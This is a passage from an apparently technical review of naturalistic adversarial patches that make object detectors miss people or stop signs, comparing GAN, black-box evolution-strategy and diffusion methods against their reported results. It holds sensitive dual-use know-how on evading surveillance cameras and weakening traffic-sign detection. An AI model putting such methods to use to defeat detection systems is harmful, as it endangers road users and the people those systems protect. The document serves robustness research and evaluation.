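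$$\hat{P}=\arg\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[J\big(h(A(P,x)),\,\varnothing\big)\big]$$

Here *h* is the detector, *J* its training loss, and *A* pastes patch *P* into image *x*. The attacker needs no labels, and lowering the loss means lowering the objectness of boxes anywhere in the image. (The paper's experimental section speaks of maximising this loss, which would encourage boxes. Its review of earlier attacks correctly has the attacker minimise it.)

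### Two patch updates per epoch

For joint training, Pavlitskaya and colleagues used DCGAN, an older and smaller generator than BigGAN, with an output of 64 × 64 pixels. They trained it on 1,385 photographs of single flowers, after removing fields of flowers and people holding bouquets from a larger collection. They kept two latent vectors. One was fresh random noise for ordinary GAN training, and the other, *zₚ*, represented the patch. In the version that worked best, each epoch went as follows:

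1. The generator makes flowers from fresh noise, the discriminator compares them with real photographs, and both networks get an ordinary GAN update.
2. The patch gets its first update, which is meant to keep it among the realistic images that the generator has learned to make.
3. The program pastes the patch, *G*(*zₚ*), into a street photograph, runs YOLOv3 and calculates the loss with empty labels.
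4. The patch gets its second update, as the gradient of the detector's loss changes *zₚ*.
5. The generator also gets a second update, this time from both losses.

In outline, the loss in step 5 is

$$L_G=L_{\text{GAN}}\big(G(z_p)\big)+J\big(h(A(G(z_p),x)),\,\varnothing\big)$$

The clearest difference between this method and a latent search is step 5, where the detector's loss can change which pictures the generator makes. Only the discriminator keeps those pictures close to real flowers.

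The other versions show that this balance is hard to strike. Without the second generator update, the patches were badly distorted and had no effect on neighbouring boxes. A plausible reason is that the generator kept changing, so a vector that worked in one epoch produced a different picture in the next. In another version, the generator was updated only once per epoch, after the discriminator and the patch. The resulting patch suppressed more neighbouring boxes but no longer looked like a flower.

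With two generator updates, the patch resembled a dandelion after 2,000 epochs and a daisy after 4,000. In a street photograph, it hid the cyclist it covered from YOLOv3, which still detected the nearby cars but with lower scores. Longer training did not reliably help. The score of one neighbouring box rose from 0.52 after 2,500 epochs to 0.68 after 5,000.

Patch size also limited these results. On the same photograph, pixel-optimised patches of 100 × 100 and 80 × 80 pixels removed every box, but a 60 × 60 patch still left one after 100,000 epochs. Even an unrestricted patch close to DCGAN's output size could not remove every box.

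### One patch for many photographs

Pavlitskaya and colleagues then trained universal patches, each meant to work on any image, on 1,101 COCO photographs of people, cars and bicycles, and tested them on 45 more. The table gives mAP and AP in per cent, and the shares assume the detector's input size of 416 × 416 pixels. "Transformations" are random changes in brightness, contrast and noise during training. "Latent shift" mixes random values into the patch in each epoch. Both were meant to stop patches from turning black.

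| Patch | Size in pixels (share of image) | mAP | AP, "person" | AP, "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.8 | 80.3 | 7.9 |
| Black square | not given | 4.2 | 55.2 | 3.1 |
| Pixel-optimised | not given | 3.4 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Pretrained BigGAN, latent shift | 128 × 128 (9.5%) | 3.8 | 41.8 | 0.3 |
| Pretrained BigGAN, transformations, first patch | 128 × 128 (9.5%) | 4.4 | 39.3 | 0.4 |
| Pretrained BigGAN, transformations, second patch | 128 × 128 (9.5%) | 4.1 | 32.0 | 0.3 |
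| Pretrained DCGAN, transformations | 64 × 64 (2.4%) | 3.8 | 41.2 | 0.3 |
| DCGAN trained with the patch | 64 × 64 (2.4%) | 3.9 | 46.0 | 0.3 |

The mAP results are of very little use for judging the attacks, because a plain black square lowered mAP by 39.6 points and the best patch lowered it by 40.4. That is an unusually large drop for an unoptimised patch, which normally does much less damage. In Lee and Kolter's experiment, DPatch left most of YOLOv3's mAP intact, and a random image was only slightly less effective. Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't explain the drop. Their figures for "person", "car" and "bicycle" average only 30% without a patch, so the unpatched mAP of 43.8% must include other classes, some of which may have had very few examples in the 45 photographs.

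AP for "person" is more informative, since the black square left it at 55.2%. The pixel-optimised patch lowered it by a further 27 points, the pretrained GANs by 13 to 23, and joint training by 9. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also report that the pixel-optimised patch suppressed every box in the test images. This is compatible with the patch's AP of 28.4%, because AP also takes low-confidence boxes into account.

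### The case for the pretrained GAN

Pavlitskaya and colleagues prefer the pretrained GAN mainly because the BigGAN patches looked the most natural of all their universal patches. They considered the attack similar in strength to conventional ones, but in their own figures for "person" the gap is at least 3.6 points, and usually more than 10.

The comparison also varies both the GAN and the training method. BigGAN was pretrained on ImageNet, and repeating that training with a patch in the loop would have taken too much compute, so joint training used DCGAN. Pavlitskaya and colleagues acknowledge that a larger GAN might have improved the joint results. When they searched a pretrained DCGAN for a universal patch, the flower came out distorted and unrecognisable. BigGAN's larger capacity, rather than the training method, could therefore account for much of the visual advantage. Pavlitskaya and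 colleagues judged the patches' appearance themselves and did not survey other viewers.

The two DCGAN patches are the fairest to compare because they share an architecture and a size. AP for "person" was 41.2% with the pretrained generator and 46.0% with joint training. This favours pretraining, but the comparison includes only one patch from each method. Hu and colleagues' results varied by about as much between starting vectors, so the 4.8-point gap could easily be chance.

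None of the GAN patches in the table had to work in a new position, either, so their effect could depend on staying in place. *Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022) tested pixel-optimised patches on the same detector and dataset. It compared each patch with a white square in the same place, to remove the effect of simply covering things up, and defined ASR as the average share of the objects detected with the white square that disappeared with the adversarial patch. A 100 × 100 patch trained at the centre of the image had an ASR of 95% there, but only about 18% after a shift of as little as one pixel. Placing the patch at random during training raised ASR across positions to 73.5%. For real-world use, the training also included changes in colour, angle and size. The paper reports an ASR of 56.1% for this case, but doesn't state how many printed tests that figure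 covers.

Results on other detectors don't settle the question. Hu and colleagues' patches worked on six detectors, which shows that searching a pretrained GAN is practical, but the patches were placed on the people they hid and weren't compared with jointly trained ones. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) extended the task of suppressing all objects to YOLOv5s and driving footage, but with a conventional patch, which took up 9.8% of the training image. Later researchers have often chosen pretrained generators, as in *Patch of Invisibility*. The savings in computation would be reason enough, because an attacker can download BigGAN and reuse it against any detector, whereas joint training needs a new GAN run for each target.

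*Generating Naturalistic Adversarial Patch Using Generative AI for Robustness Evaluation* is a later, small-scale example of joint training. In this student paper from the Bandung Institute of Technology, Sya'ban, Rinaldi and Rahardjo adapted PS-GAN to attack YOLOv8 on Indonesian traffic signs. By COCO's version of mAP, the detector scored 88.5% on clean images, 86.0% with the original scrawls and 81.4% with the adversarial ones, so the optimisation lowered the score by only 4.6 points. In a survey of 24 people, the average naturalness score fell from 43.1% for the scrawls to 32.6% for the finished patches. The tests were entirely digital and used 176 images. They put the patches on the signs themselves, so they do not show whether a patch can suppress detection of nearby objects.

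## Patches found without gradients and with diffusion models

Later researchers also used pretrained generators but changed other parts of Hu and colleagues' search. That search needs the detector's gradients, which the operator of a surveillance system would not normally share, and it can find only images that its GAN can produce. In *Patch of Invisibility* (released in 2023 and later revised), Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper searched BigGAN's latent space using only the detector's output. Others still used gradients but replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, the kind of image generator used in Stable Diffusion.

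### Estimating a gradient from scores

Lapid and colleagues can't backpropagate through the detector, so they estimate the gradient from its confidence scores. They use an evolution strategy, a method that tries random variations on the current solution and moves towards the better ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The program draws *n* random noise vectors, scales them by a small number *σ*, and adds each to the current latent vector *z*. This gives *n* candidates scattered around *z*.
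2. BigGAN turns each candidate into a patch, and the program pastes it onto the people in the training photographs.
3. The detector runs on the altered photographs, and the program calculates one loss per candidate.
4. The program combines the losses into an estimated gradient, moves *z* a step in the opposite direction, and clips it as Hu and colleagues did.

The estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

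where *εᵢ* is the *i*-th noise vector. For small *σ*, *L*(*z* + *σε*) is roughly *L*(*z*) + *σε*·∇*L*. When this is multiplied by *ε* and averaged over many draws, the first part vanishes because the noise averages to zero, and the second comes to *σ*∇*L*. Dividing by *σ* leaves the gradient.

Suppose there is only one latent number, currently 0.50, with *σ* = 0.1 and noise values of +1 and −1. The candidates are 0.60 and 0.40. If their losses are 0.70 and 0.74, the estimated gradient is (0.70 − 0.74) / (2 × 0.1) = −0.2. It is negative, so raising the latent number lowers the loss, and a step size of 0.5 moves the number to 0.60. The real search changes all 120 latent numbers at once, so it needs many candidates to separate their effects. Lapid and colleagues estimate that a good gradient estimate needs about 240 queries, two per latent number, but they used only 50 to 110 candidates per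 round and accepted a noisier one.

Their loss has three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{det}}+0.1\,L_{\text{tv}}+\lambda_{\text{cls}}\,L_{\text{cls}}$$

The detection loss multiplies objectness by "person" probability for each detected person and sums the products, whereas Hu and colleagues used only the highest product in each photograph. The second part is total variation, and the third uses an image classifier, ResNet-50, to penalise a patch that no longer looks like its intended class. Lapid and colleagues added the third part because their patches otherwise tended to become abstract. The attacker runs the classifier locally, so this part requires no queries to the target.

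Every black-box attack had a budget of 110,000 queries, based on 110 candidates per round for 1,000 rounds. The budget appears to count candidate patches, not images. The algorithm averages each candidate's loss over the training photographs, so the detector may have to process far more than 110,000 images.

### How much the attacker loses without gradients

Lapid and colleagues tested the patches on the Inria photographs at 25% of each person's box. The table shows AP for "person" in per cent, and lower figures mean stronger attacks. They ran their own attack with eight combinations of population size and classifier weight, so the table gives the best and worst results. Square Attack and Sparse-RS are published attacks that search at random over square regions of pixels.

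| Attack | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
| Evolution strategy on pixels (best) | 77.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 67.2 | 87.7 |
| Random search in BigGAN's latent space (best) | 68.2 | 67.1 | 53.5 | 61.9 | 87.0 |
| Square Attack | 43.9 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 62.8 | 86.3 |
| Sparse-RS | 41.6 | 47.1 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 82.2 |
| Evolution strategy in BigGAN's latent space (best) | 23.2 | 16.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 | 57.3 |
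| Evolution strategy in BigGAN's latent space (worst) | 33.4 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 44.1 | 77.7 |
| Hu and colleagues, white-box | 16.9 | 14.5 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 86.6 |
| Thys and colleagues, white-box | 8.4 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 43.7 | 85.9 |

Even the worst of the eight combinations beat every other black-box attack on every detector. This required both the GAN and the evolution strategy. The evolution strategy applied directly to pixels left Tiny-YOLOv3's AP at 77.7%, and random search in the latent space left it at 68.2%. Restricting the search to images a GAN can generate weakens a patch when gradients are available, but it helps when they aren't, because about a hundred noisy scores carry far more information about 120 latent numbers than about tens of thousands of pixels.

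Lapid and colleagues claim to beat both white-box methods on YOLOv5s and SSD, but in their own results, one white-box patch is stronger than their best on each detector. They beat both methods only on the transformer-based DETR, by almost 30 points. An attack with access to gradients has strictly more information, so the most likely explanation is that the white-box attacks were poorly tuned for DETR, since they were run with default settings. Lapid and colleagues also chose the best of eight results for their own method.

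Raising the classifier weight from 0.1 to 0.2 weakened the patches, increasing average AP on all five detectors by 1 to 9 points. (The paper states the opposite when discussing a separate test.) The black-box attacker therefore faces the same trade-off between strength and realism as Hu and colleagues did.

Patches were also less effective against detectors they had not been optimised against. The best Tiny-YOLOv4 patch left AP at 31.4% on Tiny-YOLOv3, 51.9% on SSD and 80.2% on DETR. An attacker therefore has good reason to query the real target if possible. But the method needs the detector's confidence scores, which some online services return but a camera system may not. All the tests were digital.

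A newer attack needs far fewer queries but solves an easier problem. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) estimate pixel gradients in a similar way, but make a separate patch for each image. The attack also chooses where to put the patch, and enlarges it only when progress stalls. On YOLOv5 it succeeded on 77.5% of images, where success means lowering the confidence of the image's top class by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less.

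MohajerAnsari and colleagues report a median of 49 queries in their text, but their results table gives 1,079. Lapid and colleagues used 110,000, which is over a thousand times the first figure but only about a hundred times the second. Their patch also works on any photograph, so if the table's figure is right, it would need fewer queries in total after about a hundred images. A person walking past a camera needs a reusable patch like this.

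### Optimising a patch through a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. To train one, a program mixes a real image *x*₀ with random noise *ε*:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As the step *t* rises from 0 to, say, 1,000, *ᾱₜ* falls from 1 to almost 0, and the image changes from a clean picture to pure noise. A neural network learns to predict the noise in *xₜ*. To generate a new image, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network's prediction to estimate the clean picture, mixes a smaller amount of noise back in, and repeats. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, do this with a compressed image and decode it at the end. Many also take a text prompt.

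An attacker can in principle use a diffusion model just like a GAN, by sending the detector's gradient back through the generator. This takes more computation than with BigGAN, which produces an image in one pass, because a diffusion model runs a large network many times and the gradient has to pass through every run. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes four attacks of this kind on detectors, which differ in the part of the process they alter.

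Lin and colleagues shortened the process. They first generate an image with Stable Diffusion from a prompt such as "A high quality photo of a Pomeranian, clean background". In each round, they add noise to the current patch up to step 500 of 1,000, then remove it in only three denoising steps with the same prompt. They paste the result onto images of people, compute the same detection loss as Hu and colleagues plus total variation, and backpropagate through the three steps to update the patch. The detector and diffusion model weights stay frozen.

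The added noise destroys some of the patch's fine detail, and the denoising replaces it with detail that suits the prompt. Each round therefore tends to remove changes that make the patch look less like a Pomeranian. With noise below about 30% of the full range, the patches resembled those from a direct latent search. Above about 70%, the gradient faded and the image stopped responding to the attack. Using the prompt in every round barely weakened the attack. YOLOv4-tiny's mAP was 8.45% with the prompt in every round and 8.21% when it was used only for the starting picture, but in the second case the patch stopped looking natural.

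Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, changed the starting noise instead. They trained a latent diffusion model on photographs of cats' faces, and wrote its starting noise as *μ* + *σε*, with *ε* drawn at random. The detector's gradient adjusts *μ* and *σ*. To stop the noise from drifting away from the standard normal distribution that the model expects, they added the penalty

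$$L_{\text{kl}}=\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2\right)$$

which is zero when *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1, and grows as either moves away. (The published formula has *μ* where the standard one has *μ*².) The penalty does the same job as clipping in the GAN search, but gradually instead of at a fixed limit. Their loss also includes total variation and the non-printability score.

### Strength against the GAN patch

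Both teams used the Inria photographs and trained each patch on the detector under test, as Hu and colleagues did. The table shows mAP in per cent, and the last column gives the share of participants in Lin and colleagues' survey who found the diffusion patch more natural than the GAN patch for the same detector.

| Detector | GAN patch (Hu and colleagues) | Diffusion patch (Lin and colleagues) | Diffusion patch (Chen and colleagues) | Preferred Lin and colleagues' patch |
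|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06 | 11.62 | 11.73 | 85.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93 | 28.53 | 31.96 | 92.1 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02 | 8.31 | 13.36 or 13.76 | 64.0 |
| YOLOv4 | 22.63 | 14.47 | 19.34 or 26.34 | 93.0 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67 | 8.45 | 15.48 | 86.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47 | 37.81 | – | 64.0 |

Lin and colleagues' patches were stronger than Hu and colleagues' GAN patches on all six detectors, but by less than two points on three of them. Hu and colleagues' results varied by more than that between starting vectors, so only the gaps on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN are large enough to take seriously. Chen and colleagues' patches were slightly stronger than the GAN's on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 and weaker on the two tiny detectors. They report two figures for YOLOv4, one above and one below the GAN's.

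The advantage disappeared when Lin and colleagues took the diffusion and GAN patches trained on YOLOv4-tiny and tested them on eight other detectors. Average mAP was 42% with the diffusion patch and 41% with the GAN patch. The diffusion patch was much better on YOLOv2 (22.80% against 34.76%) and much worse on YOLOv4 (68.89% against 46.80%). A patch trained on all nine detectors gave a lower overall average, but that isn't a test of transfer.

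They also printed their patch on a T-shirt and filmed it under nearly the same conditions as Hu and colleagues. In the two scenes where they compared the shirts, YOLOv4-tiny's mAP was 21.21% and 27.45% with the diffusion patch, and 25.00% and 33.21% with the GAN patch. The diffusion patch had a modest advantage, but the test was very small.

*BadPatch* is a useful check on the two older patches because Wang, Ma and Jiang tested both while promoting a third of their own. They define success loosely, as misleading the detector, with thresholds of 0.5 for confidence and overlap. On YOLOv4-tiny and the Inria photographs, ASR was 78.9% for the GAN patch, 75.0% for Lin and colleagues' patch, 79.1% for the new patch and 30.0% for a grey square. The GAN patch also had a higher ASR than Lin and colleagues' patch on the three other image collections they tested, though by only 0.1 points on one of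 them.

Their own patch starts from a picture that the attacker chooses. The program finds the partly noised latent that would reproduce that picture, then optimises a small, bounded change to the latent. The patch had an ASR of 75.5% after one round of optimisation and needed a second round to outperform the GAN. The second round made it look less like the original picture, according to an automatic similarity score. The patch's irregular outline was a disadvantage, since Wang and colleagues found that irregular patches of random noise were less effective than square ones of the same area.

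In *AdvLogo*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2024) report a much larger advantage for diffusion over the GAN method. They changed Stable Diffusion's starting noise and the vector that represents an empty prompt, made one patch for each of seven detectors, and tested each patch on the other six. The average mAP across all seven patches was about 48% for their method, 60% for the GAN method and 47% for pixel optimisation.

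However, their GAN patches were unusually weak. When trained and tested on YOLOv4-tiny, their GAN patch left mAP at 57.58%, whereas Hu and colleagues' three searches left it at about 15% on average. On YOLOv4, the GAN patch left mAP at 72.53%, barely lower than the 75.89% for Miao and colleagues' unoptimised diffusion picture. A GAN search that hardly works even on the detector it was trained against is weak evidence about GANs in general, so the results in *BadPatch* are a better guide to their strength.

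### Naturalness

Human ratings favour diffusion more clearly. In Lin and colleagues' direct comparisons, an average of 80.8% of participants preferred the diffusion patch, with a majority preferring it for every detector. Their separate survey of individual patches also found a large gap in favour of diffusion. The direct comparisons are stronger evidence because participants saw both pictures and didn't have to decide how natural a patch must look to count as "natural".

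Chen and colleagues report an average naturalness score of 87.3 out of 100, from surveys with 30 participants each, and say their cats scored notably higher than the older patches. YOLOv3 detected one of the printed patches as a cat, which they take as a sign of quality. This could also be a problem for the attacker, since a cat at chest height might attract an operator's attention. Miao and colleagues measured quality with a model that predicts aesthetic ratings, which scored their pictures above the GAN's, but people may still notice an attractive picture.

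The GAN patches vary so much that results from a few examples are unreliable. Lapid and colleagues asked 40 people to rate how natural three patches from each method looked, on a scale from 1 to 7, and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 100. Their own black-box patches averaged 72.3, the GAN patches of Hu and colleagues 59.6, and the patches of Thys and colleagues about 14. Hu and colleagues' three patches scored 25, 54 and 100, so the older GAN method produced the most natural-looking patch in the survey.

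These comparisons also use a GAN method from 2021, mostly based on BigGAN, so they show that newer diffusion models make better-looking patches than that method, but not how a more recent GAN would do. In some newer research, the patch is no longer a separate picture. Fang (2026), in *Synthetic Data for Object Detection*, edits images to add camouflage that suits the object or scene, and reports that people found the result less conspicuous.

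### Computing cost

None of these comparisons timed a GAN search and a diffusion search on the same hardware, but judging by the methods, GANs seem to need fewer computing resources. Lin and colleagues could run their diffusion attack on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, partly because they used only three denoising steps. Even so, to save memory, they had to process YOLOv4's training photographs one at a time, instead of eight at a time as for most detectors.

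Attacks with more steps usually approximate the gradient. One denoising step has the form

$$z_{t-1}=a_t z_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t),\qquad \frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial z_t}=a_t+b_t\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\partial z_t}$$

where *aₜ* and *bₜ* are fixed numbers and *ε_θ* is the network's noise prediction. The last term takes up most of the memory, because the program has to store the network's intermediate results. Wang and colleagues drop it in all 25 of their steps, which reduces the whole chain to multiplication by a constant. Miao and colleagues keep it only for the first of their 20 steps. Both approximations save memory, but the optimiser then ignores most of the ways in which a change to the latent will alter the later denoising.

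Using a diffusion model instead of a GAN is likely to add the most work for a black-box attacker. Lapid and colleagues chose a GAN because it generates images quickly and has a small latent space. With a 25-step diffusion model, their 110,000 candidates would take 2.75 million runs of the denoising network. The search would also be harder because Chen and colleagues' latent has 64 × 64 × 20 = 81,920 numbers. At two queries per number, a single good gradient estimate would take 163,840 queries, more than Lapid and colleagues allowed for the whole attack. An attacker might avoid this by searching only a few directions in the latent space, but the diffusion attacks described here all relied on gradients from a detector. A GAN is therefore still practical for an attacker who can only query the target, while an attacker with access to gradients can use a diffusion model to get a more natural-looking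 patch of similar strength.

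## Printed GAN patches on a stop sign

Most results for GAN and diffusion patches are digital, and the printed tests mostly used a T-shirt about two metres from a webcam. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues ran a more systematic physical test in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (2026). They fixed printed BigGAN patches to a stop sign and measured how confidently a small robot car detected the sign as they varied the distance and the patch's size and position. They also tested plain white and black squares. The detector's training images contained no patches, so the experiment tests evasion, not poisoning.

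### Building training images for one camera

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a standard collection of sign photographs, contains many clean pictures with the sign in the centre. A car's camera usually sees signs that are smaller, off to one side and surrounded by clutter. D'Urso and colleagues therefore pasted GTSRB signs onto backgrounds photographed with the camera of their own car, a Quanser QCar. To make each composite:

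1. They photographed flat calibration targets to work out how the camera's lens distorts a picture. This only had to happen once.
2. The program picked a background with nearly the same average brightness as the sign, and removed the lens distortion from it.
3. It pasted the sign at a random position and size.
4. It put the lens distortion back, and recalculated the box around the sign.

Adding the lens distortion at the end affects the sign and the background equally. If the program had pasted the sign straight onto the raw photograph, only the background would have been distorted. The distortion also moves and reshapes the sign, so the box needs recalculating.

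GTSRB has far more pictures of some signs than of others, so the program reused signs from the rarer classes. For these, it adjusted every pixel value *v* to suit the new background:

$$v'=\min\!\Big(255,\ v\,\frac{m_b}{m_s}\Big)$$

where *m_b* and *m_s* are the average pixel values of the background and the sign. For example, a sign with an average of 60 on a background with an average of 90 becomes 1.5 times brighter. A pixel of 200 would rise to 300, so the program caps it at 255. It also discarded composites that came out too dark.

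Matching the training images to the camera makes the patch test fairer, because a detector that performs poorly on images from its camera might lose confidence for reasons unrelated to the patch. However, D'Urso and colleagues did not train a second detector on ordinary GTSRB pictures, so they can't say how much the compositing helped.

### A larger model for the attack and a smaller one on the car

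D'Urso and colleagues trained two versions of YOLOv5 on the composites. They used the medium-sized YOLOv5m to optimise the patches because it gave stable gradients, and ran the much smaller YOLOv5n on the car's onboard computer, where speed matters more.

The search for patches followed Hu and colleagues' method but used the "stop sign" score instead of the "person" score. It covered several of BigGAN's classes, and three patches were printed: a peacock, a dog and a bear.

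The patches therefore had to work on a model that the attacker hadn't optimised them against, but this was an easy kind of transfer because both models belong to the same family and were trained on the same images and labels. An attacker targeting a commercial car would probably have neither its training data nor a model from the same family as its detector.

### The test grid

In each run, the car and the sign stood still for 15 seconds while YOLOv5n recorded its confidence in the stop sign in every frame. Five kinds of patch, three sizes, three positions and five distances made 225 combinations, or about 56 minutes of video. There were also runs with a bare sign. The published figures are averages over the 15 seconds and the three positions.

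The table gives the results for the large patches. The second column is the average confidence with a bare sign, and the others show how much each patch changed it.

| Distance | Bare sign | White square | Black square | Peacock | Dog | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
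| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The large GAN patches cut confidence by 0.32 to 0.36 at 0.30 m but made almost no difference at 0.90 m. Smaller patches lost their effect at shorter distances, and the small ones changed confidence by less than 0.04 at 0.38 m.

D'Urso and colleagues attribute this to the number of pixels the patch fills. At 0.30 m, the large patch covered about 14.2% of the image, the medium one 10.7% and the small one 6.3%. An object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance, so the large patch would cover roughly 3.6% at 0.60 m and 1.6% at 0.90 m. On a real road, a camera would have to be very close to a stop sign before a patch on it filled 14% of the image.

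Pixel count can't be the whole explanation, though. By the same calculation, the large patch at 0.45 m covers as much of the image (6.3%) as the small one at 0.30 m. Yet at those distances, the large GAN patches cut confidence by only 0.04 to 0.15, while the small ones cut it by 0.13 to 0.22. The detector may have been easier to disturb at close range. It was least confident about the bare sign at the two shortest distances, possibly because few of the composites contained a sign that filled so much of the frame.

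### What a plain square does

The two plain squares are controls, like the grey square in Hu and colleagues' tests, because any sticker hides part of the red octagon and the lettering. At 0.30 m, the large white square cut confidence by 0.27, about three quarters of the 0.36 drop from the strongest GAN patch. Without the controls, that whole drop would have seemed to be due to the GAN.

The table below gives the average cut from the three GAN patches minus the average cut from the two plain squares, calculated from the published results. A positive number means the GAN patches caused the larger average cut.

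| Patch size | 0.30 m | 0.38 m | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | 0.90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

The best evidence that the GAN patches work comes from the smallest size, 0.30 m. Plain squares of that size did not reduce confidence at all, whereas the bear patch reduced it by 0.22. Covering the sign can't explain that difference, so the content of the picture must matter.

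From 0.45 m onwards, the GAN patches had no average advantage over plain squares. At 0.60 m, the large black square cut confidence by 0.146, compared with 0.106 for the best of the three GAN patches. At 0.90 m, the large white square was the only large patch with a noticeable effect.

Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. The small white square appeared to raise confidence by 0.02 at two distances, which is more likely chance than a real benefit, and D'Urso and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between repeated runs. Using two colours was helpful because white was the stronger control at some distances and black at others. Testing only a white square would have missed the result at 0.60 m.

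D'Urso and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues in their T-shirt test, report no result for an unoptimised picture, so any busy, colourful image could produce part of the advantage at close range.

### Lower confidence and missed signs

A detector misses a sign only if its confidence falls below the operator's threshold, and D'Urso and colleagues don't give a threshold or count missed signs. For the large patches at 0.30 m, subtracting the cuts in confidence from the bare-sign figures gives averages of 0.42 to 0.46 for the GAN patches and 0.51 to 0.55 for the plain squares. With a threshold of 0.5, only the GAN averages are too low for a detection. At 0.38 m, the averages for all five patches are below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, which Thys and colleagues used in their test, no average is low enough for a miss at any distance.

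An average can also hide very different outcomes. A sign that scores 0.42 in every frame has the same average as one that scores 0.80 in half the frames and 0.04 in the rest. At a threshold of 0.4, the detector would find the first sign in every frame but the second in only half of them. Averaging over the three positions could likewise hide that one worked much better than the other two. D'Urso and colleagues also don't explain what value they recorded for a frame in which YOLOv5n drew no box around the sign.

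A car may still stop at a sign that its detector misses in some frames, because it approaches the sign from a distance, where the patches hardly worked. At 0.90 m, the detector's confidence was still at least 0.88 with every large GAN patch, so a car that responds to its first clear detection would already have begun to brake. D'Urso and colleagues conclude that the lower confidence can significantly affect navigation, but they didn't test this, since the car never moved. They plan to have stop-sign detections control the brakes and to measure where the car detects the sign and how far from the correct point it stops.

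### Transfer to other detectors

An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses needs a patch that works on several. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, a method that doesn't use a GAN. It optimises the pixels of one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN at once. During training, it replaces random parts of the patch with a constant colour, so that the effect doesn't depend on one small area.

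AdvAD also adjusts how much each detector counts. In simplified form, the weight *α* of detector *m* changes after each step by

$$\alpha_m\leftarrow\alpha_m-\eta\,L_m$$

where *Lₘ* is the attack's loss on that detector and *η* is a small step size. The program then rescales the weights. If two detectors start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.8 and 0.4, a step size of 0.1 gives 0.42 and 0.46, or 0.48 and 0.52 after rescaling. The detector that the patch is fooling less therefore loses influence. Zhu and colleagues intended this to stop the detector with the larger loss from dominating, but it made little difference. Without it, mAP was only 0.1 to 0.4 points higher.

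They tested the patches digitally on COCO and PASCAL VOC, placing one at the centre of each object. They also trained patches on other pairs of the three detectors, which shows how well each patch works on the detector left out. The table gives mAP on COCO in per cent. NPAP is evidently Hu and colleagues' GAN method, and AdvPatch is an earlier patch attack trained on a single detector.

| Detector under test | White square | NPAP, trained on YOLOv4 | AdvPatch, trained on YOLOv5 | AdvAD, trained on the other two detectors |
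|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 53.75 | 42.65 | – | 28.15 |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.61 | 39.82 | 33.57 | 33.87 |
| SSD | 52.07 | 45.71 | 37.47 | 32.08 |

AdvAD lowered mAP much more than the white square did on all three detectors, so its effect transferred. The GAN patch also transferred, but it lowered mAP by only 6 to 11 points more than the square did. This agrees with the earlier finding that GAN patches are much less effective against detectors they weren't trained on.

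The case for training on two detectors is weaker than Zhu and colleagues suggest. On Faster R-CNN, AdvPatch did slightly better after training on YOLOv5 alone. Results also seem to vary widely between runs. An AdvAD patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD left YOLOv5's mAP at 33.09%, whereas one trained without YOLOv5 left it at 28.15%. Zhu and colleagues define the strength of an attack as the drop in mAP from clean images, but their results don't include mAP on clean images.

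For the physical test, they printed patches and photographed vehicles and people outdoors and indoors. They claim high success rates, but show only example pictures and don't count detections. The same is true of their tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, where they put patches on the flat sides and backs of trucks. D'Urso and colleagues' experiment is narrower, but its measurements make it much stronger evidence about printed patches.

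Both studies are from 2026, but neither used a recent detector. YOLOv5 appeared in 2020, and SSD and Faster R-CNN are older. Earlier digital tests included somewhat newer models, such as YOLOv7-tiny and YOLOv8, but the measured results for printed GAN patches come from YOLOv4-tiny and YOLOv5n. These results are poor evidence of how such patches would perform against the newest detectors in 2026.

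### From simulated images to real ones

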